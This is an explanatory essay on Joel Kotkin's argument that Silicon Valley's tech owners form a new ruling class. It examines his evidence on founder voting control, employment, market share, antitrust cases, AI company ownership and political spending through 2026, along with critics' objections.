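# Joel Kotkin on Silicon Valley's tech oligarchs as a new ruling class

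## Who Joel Kotkin is and what he argues

Joel Kotkin is an American writer on cities, demography and class, and a fellow in urban studies at Chapman University in California. His books include *The City: A Global History* and *The Next Hundred Million* (2010), a forecast of American life in 2050. Much of his work defends the suburbs. He wants planners to favour middle-class families and single-family houses, and he doubts that rail transit always suits a modern city. He writes regularly for The Daily Telegraph, as he did for The Daily Beast until 2022 and The Spectator until the end of 2025.

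Since 2013 Kotkin has also argued that the founders, leading owners and top executives of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and similar firms are becoming a new ruling class, with interests that differ from those of most Americans. He calls these people "tech oligarchs" and sometimes uses the term for the firms too.

The earliest of Kotkin's main statements of this argument is *America's New Oligarchs* (2013), an essay for The Daily Beast. He wrote it in response to Fwd.us, a lobbying group that Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg was funding to push for immigration reform. His book *The New Class Conflict* followed in September 2014, and the online magazine Spiked published his essay *The New Masters of the Universe* in December 2015. He returned to the subject in Quillette and The Daily Beast in 2019. *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020) extended the claim to Europe and Asia. He applied it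 to artificial intelligence in "The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God", an essay posted on his website on 1 June 2026.

Kotkin hedges more than his titles suggest. In 2013 he called the new class "potentially dominant". In 2015 he wrote that its rise "could conceivably be slowed or even reversed", although by the end of the same essay he wrote that the oligarchs "already control California". So for the country as a whole he is describing a trend, which one bad year for the tech industry would not disprove.

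### The argument step by step

Kotkin does not number his steps, but the essays of 2013 and 2015 share a structure:

1. Control of digital markets produces very large fortunes, and few people hold them. Kotkin's comparison is with John D. Rockefeller, who grew rich by controlling the market for oil. Online services tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that size itself makes the service cheaper or more useful, so one supplier pulls ahead. The founders have also kept far larger stakes in their firms than the heads of oil or car companies hold in theirs.
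2. The owners turn money and platforms into influence. Money pays for campaigns and lobbyists, and it buys newspapers. The platforms carry other people's news and entertainment and collect personal data about their users. Kotkin quotes the Fwd.us prospectus on this: "we control massive distribution channels, both as companies and individuals."
3. The firms need few workers in the United States. Contractors in Asia make the hardware, and software takes a small staff. The owners therefore lose little when American wages stagnate or when electricity and housing become dearer.
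4. People with this much wealth and reach, whose interests have parted from the public's, form a new ruling class.

Kotkin's argument depends mostly on his claim about workers. Without it, he would only be describing rich people who lobby, and the United States has always had those. Energy is his clearest example. He says tech owners can support climate policies that raise the price of power because a company can move its server farms to the Pacific Northwest or the South, while many other industries see the same policies as a threat to their existence. He calls the owners' environmentalism "entirely sincere", but thinks the effects on poorer people are the same whether it is sincere or not.

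Kotkin himself points to a gap in this argument. In the Spiked essay, he writes that most tech firms avoid trouble with blue-collar workers and unions because they have few of either, and he names Amazon as the exception. A company with a large warehouse workforce has an ordinary employer's stake in American labour law and wages. It may still want things the public does not, but Kotkin would need a different reason to think so.

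The argument also depends on how one defines the public interest. A Foreign Affairs review, which Kotkin reprints on his page for the 2014 book, listed what he thinks the middle class needs: cheap energy, heavy industry, land-use rules that favour single-family housing, cheaper home ownership and tighter border control. He had already defended much of this programme as an urbanist. A reader who thinks that dense cities and a high price on carbon serve most people would accept Kotkin's account of what the owners want but see much less conflict between that and the public interest.

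### The clerisy and the yeomanry

Kotkin thinks the owners need an ally to rule. He calls this ally the clerisy, a group made up of academics, journalists, officials and cultural figures. Samuel Taylor Coleridge used the word in 1830 for the people who carry a society's highest ideals and pass them on. Kotkin gives the group the same role but does not share Coleridge's admiration for it. The economist Arnold Kling quotes Kotkin's explanation of the alliance in his Econlib review of the 2020 book. Oligarchs and clerisy often attend the same schools and live in similar neighbourhoods. They hold similar views on globalism, credentials and the authority of experts, and the clerisy spreads those views to everyone else as "a secular orthodoxy" without anyone having to give orders. In *Who Rules America?*, a review of the 2014 book for the libertarian magazine Reason, the legal scholar Gary Chartier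 notes that Kotkin expects factions within each group to compete.

The people Kotkin writes for rank below the oligarchs and the clerisy. In 2014 he called the middle class the yeomanry, after the small landowners of pre-industrial England, and put a propertyless class of serfs beneath it. By 2020 he used "yeomanry" for the whole Third Estate, the medieval name for commoners, and divided it into a property-owning middle class under pressure and a working class that is losing any prospect of owning much. He likens the clerisy to the medieval clergy and the oligarchs to the aristocracy. By neo-feudalism he means this whole order of fixed ranks with little movement between them.

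Kotkin calls the settlement that would hold such a society together "oligarchical socialism". The owners keep the wealth, and the state supports everyone else through benefits, perhaps including a universal basic income. In a passage quoted in the conservative magazine Chronicles' review, he says this redistribution would meet people's material needs but "would not promote upward mobility or threaten the dominance of the oligarchs". This is an unusual interpretation of rich people's support for welfare, and probably his most original point. It also lets him count both support for redistribution and opposition to it as evidence of an owner's class interest. Quillette's *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, a mostly friendly review, disputes the word "socialism" because the tech elite still backs private enterprise and free trade, and adds that living on a basic income is "surely better than starving".

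### Earlier tycoons and medieval lords

Kotkin compares the tech oligarchs with two earlier sets of industrialists. The more recent is the founding generation of Silicon Valley: David Packard of Hewlett-Packard, Robert Noyce and Andrew Grove of Intel, and Jerry Sanders of the chipmaker AMD. He describes them as centrist and pragmatic, for material reasons. The military and NASA subsidised the early Valley. Its firms sold industrial products against fierce competition and employed large numbers of ordinary workers, so their leaders cared about cheap power and water, reasonable labour rules and the health of manufacturing in general. Then Asian competition and Californian regulation pushed the factories out, and in Kotkin's account the political outlook associated with them disappeared too.

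Kotkin compares the tech oligarchs with earlier industrialists such as Andrew Carnegie and Henry Ford. Carnegie and Ford exploited workers in Pittsburgh and Detroit, he writes, but had to face the political consequences because those workers lived, organised and voted in the same country. The equivalent workers today are in Chengdu and Guangzhou. He also says that only grassroots opposition limited the damage done by the magnates who controlled rail freight and energy prices. He worries that the old source of opposition has moved abroad while the tech oligarchs have gained a hold on information. Still, in a 2014 column for the Orange County Register, which reappeared in New Geography as *Silicon Valley's Chips off the Old Block*, he allowed that the country had benefited from the industrialists' often ruthless actions and might benefit again.

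The medieval comparison has fared worse with reviewers, including those who like the book. The Chronicles reviewer calls it inexact. He argues that feudalism gave serfs more chance to rise than ancient slavery had given slaves, and that it allowed a scattered class of freeholders to grow. He suggests Henry VIII's seizure of the English monasteries as a closer parallel, because it moved widely spread wealth into fewer hands. Casey Chalk, writing for The University Bookman, faults Kotkin's grasp of medieval thought and points out that monasteries drove economic life and that the university is a medieval invention. Both objections concern the Middle Ages, so Kotkin could accept them without changing his account of the present.

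The Quillette review raises a harder problem, which is that feudal societies had weak central states, while Kotkin expects the state to grow stronger. If he is right, government officials will be powerful too, and he needs to explain why the owners would direct the officials and not the other way round.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov attacked "techno-feudal" theories from the left in New Left Review in 2022. He argued that the big platforms still behave as capitalist firms, investing heavily and competing with one another, rather than simply collecting rent. This only slightly weakens Kotkin's case, because his neo-feudalism is mainly about rank and mobility rather than how firms earn their profits. It is more relevant to his 2014 column, which attributed Bill Gates's fortune largely to monopoly rent.

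### Objections to his evidence and his cast

Kling mainly objects to Kotkin's method. He writes that the footnotes in the 2020 book make it look more scholarly than it is, since many of them cite rhetorical flourishes by journalists and commentators rather than research. He also thinks Kotkin presents only one side of the dispute over whether middle-class living standards have stagnated, and does not engage with economists such as Russ Roberts and Michael Strain, who say the decline is overstated. It is therefore worth tracing Kotkin's figures to their source before relying on them. Kling still finds the general thesis persuasive. He admits that the dominance of five tech companies has confounded people like him, who expected the internet to favour small firms.

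Chartier thinks a full account of class conflict in America would also need to include Wall Street, military contractors, the entertainment industry and politicians, who all have power and interests of their own. Like an older libertarian tradition, he holds that a group's class position comes from its ties to the state rather than from what it owns. On this view, the tech fortunes rest on patents, copyright, government contracts and local land-use rules, so a government could weaken the oligarchs by withdrawing privileges it gave them. The Financial Times added that leaders of traditional industries had also embraced ideas such as sustainability, so support for green policy does not distinguish a separate tech class.

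Even sympathetic readers of the 2014 book have disagreed about who the oligarchs are. The book's description places them in Silicon Valley, while the New York Post took Kotkin to mean Silicon Valley and Hollywood, and Foreign Affairs, Silicon Valley and Wall Street. The oligarchs Kotkin described sided with Barack Obama's Democrats, but by 2024 they had split between the parties.

### What would show that a ruling class exists

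Political scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about how much power makes a group a ruling class. Jeffrey Winters, whom Kotkin cites, sets one of the lower standards. He defines oligarchs as people with enough concentrated wealth to use it to defend or enlarge that wealth and their own social position. Under this definition, oligarchs can exist in a working democracy and lose most arguments, provided they protect their money. Kotkin's tax examples fit this definition well. He says Facebook paid no tax for 2012 on a profit of more than $1 billion, and Microsoft used loopholes to avoid nearly $7 billion in tax from 2009 onwards.

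Calling a group a "ruling class" requires more evidence. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Robert Dahl complained that people could state the theory in a form "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to rule it, a believer can posit hidden leaders behind them, and then others behind those. To prevent this, Dahl set three conditions. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group. There must be a fair sample of important political decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of any other likely group, and its preferences must regularly prevail in those cases.

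Kotkin's first essay describes a dispute of the kind Dahl would want to study. The 2013 immigration bill would have required companies to make a good-faith effort to hire Americans before bringing in foreign engineers, and Facebook's lobbyists pressed lawmakers to remove the requirement. The owners wanted it removed and many American programmers presumably wanted it kept, so a researcher could record who won. The Senate passed the wider bill that June, but the House never voted on it. Dahl would want many more such cases, chosen without knowing the results.

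Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl's test in 1962, arguing that powerful people can keep an issue from ever coming to a decision, which leaves nothing to count. Steven Lukes (2021) argues in *Power: A Radical View* that power can also shape what people want, so that they accept their place without complaint. Kotkin makes this sort of claim about the clerisy and the platforms, and Dahl's method would largely miss the influence he describes. But the claim is also open to Dahl's worry about disproof, because Kotkin can attribute public agreement with the owners to the clerisy's persuasion and any disagreement to the yeomanry's resistance.

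Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, takes a position between the two. He argues that nobody can reliably reconstruct most decisions without archives or later revelations, partly because politicians have reasons to muddle the record. He proposes combining four signs of power: who gets most of what people value, who is over-represented in key positions, who wins decisions, and whom knowledgeable observers consider powerful. Dahl's side replied that a skewed distribution of wealth may be an accident and that people in high office may be figureheads, so Domhoff wants the signs to overlap. He concludes that the corporate rich as a whole dominate American government, and that when a company or industry loses, it is usually to another industry. This is also awkward for Kotkin, because such a ruling class would be neither new nor especially technological.

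Kotkin's early essays offer the strongest evidence on the first of Domhoff's signs of power, the size of the fortunes. They mostly show people leaving the Obama administration for jobs at Uber, Google and Amazon, rather than moving from tech companies into key positions in government. They offer the least evidence that tech firms won policy decisions, noting only that firms lobbied against privacy bills and that privacy penalties were small compared with profits.

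## Wealth, founder control and market share

Kotkin begins with company figures, most of which he first gave in the 2013 essay. He wrote that Mark Zuckerberg owned 29.3% of Facebook, and that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, together controlled about two thirds of Google's votes. Rex Tillerson, the chief executive of Exxon, controlled 0.04% of Exxon's stock. Google was worth about five times as much as General Motors and had a quarter as many workers.

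Kotkin valued Zuckerberg's stake at $9.8 billion, which implies that all of Facebook was worth about $33 billion, when its shares were trading at nearly twice that. This error does little harm because it understates his case. The comparison with Tillerson is a bigger problem, because Tillerson was a hired manager, and hired managers own very little of tech firms too. Tim Cook, who took over Apple from Steve Jobs, held about 0.02% of it in 2025. The Ford family is a fairer comparison with Zuckerberg. Its special shares make up about 2% of Ford Motor's stock but carry 40% of the votes. Kotkin wrote that no direct shareholder owned even 1% of Ford, and so missed an old industrial firm that a founder's descendants still largely control.

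### How founders keep control

Voting control is the share of shareholder votes a person holds. It can far exceed the share of the company that person owns, because a company may issue classes of stock with different voting rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 15 carry ten votes each while the other 85 carry one. The founder then has 150 of 235 votes, or 64%, while owning 15% of the company. The founder could sell shares until they owned about 9% of the company before losing the majority of votes.

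Meta, Facebook's parent company, is close to this example. In 2025 Zuckerberg owned about 13% of it and had about 61% of the votes. His stake is less than half what it was in 2013, but he still cannot lose a shareholder vote. Page and Brin together had a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, without counting Schmidt's. All three men have also become much richer. Forbes estimated Zuckerberg's fortune at $216 billion in spring 2025, Page's at $144 billion and Brin's at $138 billion. Kotkin's 2013 figure for Page and Brin was just over $20 billion each.

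Kotkin was right about founder control at Google and Facebook, but they are not typical of his list. In 2019 he named Amazon, Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft as the core of the oligarchy. Amazon gives every share one vote, and Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of the shares. No founder controls Apple or Microsoft. In *Our Mad Aristos* (2022), Kotkin described the people running the big tech firms as mostly "second-generation bureaucrats". That is a fair description of Apple and Microsoft, but it is hard to reconcile with an argument about founders who never give up control of their companies.

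Founder control is spreading beyond tech. In the Fortune article *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 tech companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Investors have had little reason to refuse such shares, since Ritter found that tech companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

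A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore other shareholders and spend the company's money on projects they dislike. This control only gives the founder power over the company. To show that founders also have power over the public, Kotkin needs further arguments, starting with his claim that these companies have few workers to answer to.

### How many people the firms employ

Kotkin's headcounts have aged badly. The table sets the figures he gave in 2013 beside those in the companies' annual reports for 2024.

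| Company | Kotkin, 2013 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 50,000 | 183,000 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 4,600 | 74,000 |
| Amazon | not given | 1,556,000 |
| General Motors | 200,000 | 162,000 |
| Ford | 164,000 | 171,000 |
| Exxon | over 100,000 | 61,000 |

Alphabet now employs more people than General Motors and was worth roughly forty times as much at the end of 2024. The gap in market value per worker has therefore widened, from about 20 to 1 on Kotkin's figures to about 35 to 1. His point is stronger than when he made it if he meant that tech firms create a lot of wealth for each job, but not if he meant that they employ few people, which is no longer true of Google and was never true of Amazon.

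Amazon is too large to treat as an exception. The five firms Kotkin named in 2019 together employed about 2.2 million people in 2024, about seven in ten of them at Amazon. Around a million of Amazon's workers are in the United States. Kotkin's claim that tech owners lose little when American wages stagnate cannot apply to Amazon.

Kotkin's original comparison also used a worldwide figure for General Motors, although his argument is about American jobs. Only about half of those employees worked in North America. A count of direct employees also leaves out contractors. Kotkin cites a New York Times estimate that about 700,000 people made Apple's products for subcontractors, almost none of them in the United States. His claim about workers fits Apple's manufacturing better than any other example on his list.

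### Market shares and natural monopoly

Kotkin gave his fullest list of market shares in *What Do the Oligarchs Have in Mind for Us?*, a 2019 Quillette article. Google had nearly 90% of search advertising. Amazon had about 75% of American e-book sales and nearly 40% of the world's cloud computing business. Google and Apple together supplied more than 95% of operating systems for mobile devices, and Microsoft supplied more than 80% of those for personal computers. Facebook had almost 80% of mobile social traffic.

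Citing a World Bank study, Kotkin attributes these shares to natural monopoly. A search engine that cost $10 billion a year to run, however many people used it, would cost $10 per user with a billion users. A rival with the same running costs but only 100 million users would spend $100 per user. The larger engine also handles more searches, which its owner can use to improve the results. Social networks benefit from size in a different way, because each new member gives others another reason to join.

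These advantages of size do not always leave one winner. Phone software has two main suppliers, and cloud computing has at least three large ones. Amazon's share of the cloud market has fallen since Kotkin wrote. Synergy Research Group put it at about 30% in 2025, compared with about 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google. Amazon's earlier 40% share was not a monopoly, and the later figures suggest that rivals can still gain ground.

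Some of Kotkin's comparisons do not work. In 2013 he compared the proportion of Americans and Canadians who used Facebook (over half) with carmakers' shares of the American market (about a fifth at most). Carmakers' shares add up to 100%, because when General Motors sells a car, Ford has usually lost that sale. But people who use Facebook can also use YouTube and TikTok, so several services can each reach more than half the population. To compare Facebook with a carmaker, Kotkin would need its share of something that companies divide between them, such as users' time or advertising revenue. His figure for phone software is a share of this kind, and it is far higher than any carmaker's.

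Kotkin makes another mismatched comparison in both of his 2026 essays on AI. In *The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God* (2026), he writes that by some measures Apple "alone is worth twice the GDP of Mexico". A company's market value is a stock, the price on one day of all the profits that investors expect it ever to make, while GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in a year. Comparing them is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary. Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $416 billion, less than a quarter of Mexico's GDP, and even that figure overstates Apple's own output because it includes the value of everything the company buys from suppliers. Apple is a huge company, but the comparison wrongly suggests that it commands more resources than a country of about 130 million people.

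### What the antitrust cases achieved

In *The Tech Oligarchs Are Going to Destroy Democracy*, a 2019 Daily Beast essay, Kotkin wrote that "only government action of some kind can stop them now." He did not say what kind, and his one example of a "hopeful first step" was opposition in Washington to Facebook's plan for its own currency. The opponents won, and the project folded in January 2022. Kling complains in his Econlib review that the final part of Kotkin's 2020 book, titled "A Manifesto for the Third Estate", restates the problem instead of proposing a solution, so anyone looking for policies "will be disappointed".

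This is a fair criticism, and the idea of natural monopoly strengthens it. If size makes one search engine better and cheaper than two, splitting Google in half may only lead to one half dominating again. The usual answer to a natural monopoly is to regulate it as a utility. If a company instead holds its position through unfair contracts or by buying rivals, banning the contracts or undoing the purchases makes more sense. Kotkin uses the language of natural monopoly and also calls for a fight against monopoly, but he doesn't choose between these remedies.

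Federal enforcers under Donald Trump and Joe Biden brought five monopoly cases against four of the companies between 2020 and 2024.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search, where it handled about 90% of queries, and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 alone, mostly to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. These payments suggest that Google partly bought the dominance that its size alone was supposed to secure. Mehta also found that Google lacked monopoly power in search advertising as a whole, the market Kotkin had cited.

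In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and let it keep paying for default placement. Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The states that joined the case want the payments banned, arguing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The two sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

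**Google advertising technology.** Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the software that publishers use to sell advertising space. In September 2026 she ordered Google to open up this technology but declined to break up the business. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department welcomed the order and left open a possible appeal of the refusal.

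**Meta.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its case to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. Kotkin's figure of 80% of "mobile social traffic" is open to the same objection, because it depends on which apps count as social. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

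The Justice Department accuses Apple of illegally protecting the iPhone from competition. The FTC accuses Amazon of using its power over independent sellers to keep prices up across online retail. Neither case had reached trial by September 2026. That month, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put the government's record in trying to break up big tech companies at 0–3.

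The cases have led to rulings that Google broke the law in two separate fields, limits on its contracts, and duties to share data and technology. They have not forced any company to sell a business or any founder to give up votes or shares. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the remedies fall well short of the offences. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, so he is hardly neutral, but his description of the outcome is accurate.

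It is debatable how much the antitrust cases help Kotkin. The courts have confirmed his view of Google and, so far, rejected it for Meta. The cases are also open contests of the kind Dahl wanted to count. Administrations of both parties sued the companies against the owners' wishes, but the owners kept their companies whole in all three cases that reached a decision. I hesitate to attribute that to political power, because the judges applied legal tests that make it hard to break up any company.

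### Who owns the AI companies

Kotkin's latest claim about concentration concerns AI. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (October 2026), he wrote that some AI companies may become "new elite players", but that many are "largely owned by the existing tech oligarchies". He supports this with what he calls a recent remark by an analyst, "There is no AI without Big Tech." The remark comes from an article that Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker published in MIT Technology Review in December 2023, almost three years earlier. They mainly argued that AI start-ups depend on big tech companies for computing power and customers, which does not show that those companies own them.

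OpenAI comes closest to fitting the claim. When it reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In February 2026, OpenAI announced another $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated that this would leave Microsoft with 23%, SoftBank with 13%, Amazon with 6% and Nvidia with 4%. Later reports roughly match his estimates. SoftBank has completed its investment and holds about 13%, according to Sina's report on its November 2026 results, and the Financial Times put Amazon's stake at about 5% in July. The big American tech firms therefore own about a third of OpenAI, or a little under half with SoftBank included. However, the Foundation appoints the whole board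 and can replace any director at any time.

Ownership and control are even further apart at Anthropic. When the company went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that could eventually raise its stake to 23.6%. But all of this is non-voting stock. In its October filing, Anthropic set out a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and belongs to a company of its seven co-founders. The share gives no claim on profits, and new stock cannot dilute it. The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly 13% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would still keep the special share's votes. They therefore need almost no stock to keep a majority, whereas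 the founder in the earlier example needed at least 9%.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, limits the founders' control by electing a majority of the board, which Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts at four of seven directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Amazon and Google have no vote, so Anthropic is better evidence that a few founders can keep control of a powerful company than that the old giants own the new ones.

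Siegler suspects that the giants avoid controlling stakes only because these would alarm regulators. They may not need such stakes, because Anthropic already depends on them for computing capacity and sales. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that these partners compete with it and may put their own computing needs first. Kak, West and Whittaker's argument about dependence is therefore much stronger than the claim about ownership that Kotkin bases on it. Google and Amazon also depend on Anthropic for more than $230 billion in future payments.

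## Donations, lobbying and media ownership

Lobbying is the most direct way for tech owners to turn company wealth into political influence. Kotkin wrote in 2013 that Facebook's lobbying budget had grown from $351,000 in all of 2010 to $2.45 million in the first quarter of 2013, and that Google had spent a record $18 million in 2012.

Facebook's spending on federal lobbying kept rising, and its parent company, Meta, spent $26.29 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on tech companies. That is about 75 times what Facebook spent in 2010. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.62 million, less than Google spent in 2012 even before adjusting for inflation. Meta's spending has since levelled off. It was $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying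 again* (2026), and $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Lobbying spending is now growing fastest at AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

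These are small sums for such companies. In 2025, Meta spent about $1.30 on lobbying for every $10,000 of revenue, so it could easily spend far more. Other interests already do, including the National Association of Realtors, which represents estate agents and spent more than $80 million in 2024. Lobbying totals show that tech companies now take Washington seriously, as Kotkin said, but the totals don't set tech owners apart from other well-funded groups.

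### Owners' donations and employees' donations

In the 2015 essay, Kotkin wrote that donations from the "communications and electronics sector" were split about evenly between the parties in 2000 but favored Democrats by more than two to one by 2012. That category is a poor measure of the oligarchs' own donations because it includes film studios, broadcasters and phone companies, and combines employees' donations with owners'.

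Kotkin (2024) later reported, in *Trump is Dividing America’s Oligarchs*, that 88% of donations from Google's employees in 2020 and 77% of those from Amazon's went to Joe Biden. These figures reflect the politics of engineers and office staff, so they don't show what owners such as Larry Page want.

Tech owners' donations follow a different pattern from their employees'. Elon Musk spent about $290 million in 2024 helping Donald Trump and other Republicans, while Bill Gates gave $50 million to support Kamala Harris. The gap between owners and staff is just as wide in AI. In his October 2026 essay for spiked, Kotkin wrote that employees of leading AI firms had given $2 million to Democrats, almost ten times what they gave Republicans. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-AI network.

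### What the money bought in 2026

Leading the Future works through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

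The two networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million of support from Leading the Future, the most it spent backing any candidate in a competitive race. By then, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

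Super PACs can make their results look better by spending on candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto network, which Andreessen and Horowitz's firm also funds, claimed success in 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million on races it lost. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

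Political spending was more successful in primaries, where fewer people vote and many know little about the candidates. White found that crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it backing winners. A donor may also benefit from a losing campaign if it frightens other politicians. White thinks much of the industry's influence in Congress comes from this fear, and that the November results have weakened it.

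The companies are also spending heavily on state politics. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that tech interests supplied at least a fifth of the contributions to outside groups spending on California's 2026 legislative races. Google, Meta and Sergey Brin were among the large donors. State law limits a person's contributions to a legislative candidate to $5,900 per election, but these groups have no such limit.

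### From one camp to two

Kotkin has revised his account of the oligarchs' politics several times. In 2019, he wrote that they wanted to be rid of Trump, who owed them "little or nothing", and that they were pinning their hopes on Harris. They preferred her to Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, who wanted to tax and regulate them.

After Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, Kotkin began to write about the oligarchs as a divided class. He gave his fullest explanation six months later in *The Battle of the Oligarchs* (Kotkin, 2025), where he argued that the divisions were largely about what each company makes. Software, social media and online retail companies favoured the Democrats. Musk builds cars and rockets, so he needs cheap energy, plenty of land and flexible labour laws. Weapons companies such as Anduril and Palantir stood to gain from military spending. Kotkin welcomed the split as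 a "rare opportunity" for ordinary people to make the oligarchs compete for their support.

In *Can Tech Oligarchs Thrive Under Trump?*, from early 2017, Kotkin divided business into a "real" economy that backed Trump and an "ephemeral" one that opposed him, with Musk caught between them. By 2024, he was applying the same division within the tech industry.

Kotkin's explanation doesn't fit Trump's new supporters very well. His list of them includes Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel, David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, all investors who made much of their money from software, and Palantir sells software too. The New York Review of Books offered a simpler explanation for Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, that they had a lot to gain from a president who would leave crypto and AI alone. By their own account, they are the world's biggest crypto investors and also run AI funds worth billions.

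Some software companies also moved toward Trump after he won. Kotkin had counted Meta among the Democrats' supporters, but Mark Zuckerberg later joined the White House's AI advisory council, alongside Andreessen, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). This looks more like companies following whoever holds office than a political difference between makers and coders. The appointments also provide evidence, which Kotkin's early essays lacked, of tech owners entering government instead of hiring former officials.

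By October 2026 Kotkin was again describing a single dominant group. In spiked, he called the elite tech companies "far more powerful" than Trump and compared their relationship with politicians to that of the barons with King John, whom they forced to accept limits on his power at Runnymede. Favours had gone in both directions over the previous two years. In 2025 Meta, X and YouTube paid Trump and his fellow plaintiffs about $60 million to settle lawsuits over their suspended accounts. According to Issue One, the White House stepped in in 2026 to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety.

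The same essay quotes Jim Wunderman, former head of the Bay Area Council, a business group, who says chief executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies outrank presidents. Kotkin might answer that a president needs the companies, while the companies need engineers who can easily leave, but that would mean much of the power belongs to skilled professionals and the owners rule less than he says. Wunderman's remark may also be out of date, because in 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against its contract with the Israeli government.

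### Whether rivals can rule together

The split makes Dahl's test hard to apply, because the test requires a well-defined group whose preferences can win or lose. Gates and Musk backed opposing candidates in 2024, so one of them was bound to be on the winning side, and that result can't count as a victory for tech oligarchs as a class.

Kotkin's best reply is that rivals may still want the same things on tax, labour and regulation. This holds up well on tax. The 2025 budget law again let companies deduct the full cost of research done in the United States in the year they spend the money, which saves large tech firms billions. In the summer of 2025, Canada also dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

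Labour policy supports Kotkin's argument less well. Tech companies have wanted more H-1B visas, which let them hire skilled foreigners, since before his first essay on the tech oligarchs. Musk loudly defended the visas in December 2024, but nine months later Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers living abroad.

Regulation has divided the companies most. The table lists prominent disputes and what came of them.

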